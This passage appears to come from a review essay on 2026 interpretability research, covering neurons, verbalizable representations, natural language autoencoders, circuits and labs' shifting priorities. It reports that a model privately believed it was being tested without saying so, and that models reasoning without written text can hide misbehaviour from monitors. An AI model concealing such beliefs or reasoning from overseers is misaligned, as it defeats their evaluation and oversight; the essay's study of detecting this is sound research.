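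In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore practical tools, but a direction can steer a model well even if the model doesn't normally use it as a unit.

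Researchers at Anthropic have also moved towards larger units. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) borrow from the theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They report a similar privileged set of representations in language models, which they identify by the concepts a model is ready to put into words. This unit is defined by how the rest of the model can use it, and they make no claim about subjective experience.

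In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed list of units. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations. Two different descriptions could lead to the same vector, so the identifiability problem remains.

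A circuit's boundaries are no easier to identify. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, but concludes that defining a circuit is the harder problem.

Some laboratories have made that problem less of a priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to safety work that could matter within 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without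 writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of misbehaviour.

Lindsey's update is a statement of priorities, so it is not evidence against any particular unit. The change in priorities doesn't make neuroscience's lessons less relevant either. Lindsey notes that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator might decode "this is a test" from the model's activations, but to find out whether that information influenced the decision, they would still have to change it and see whether the model acted differently.
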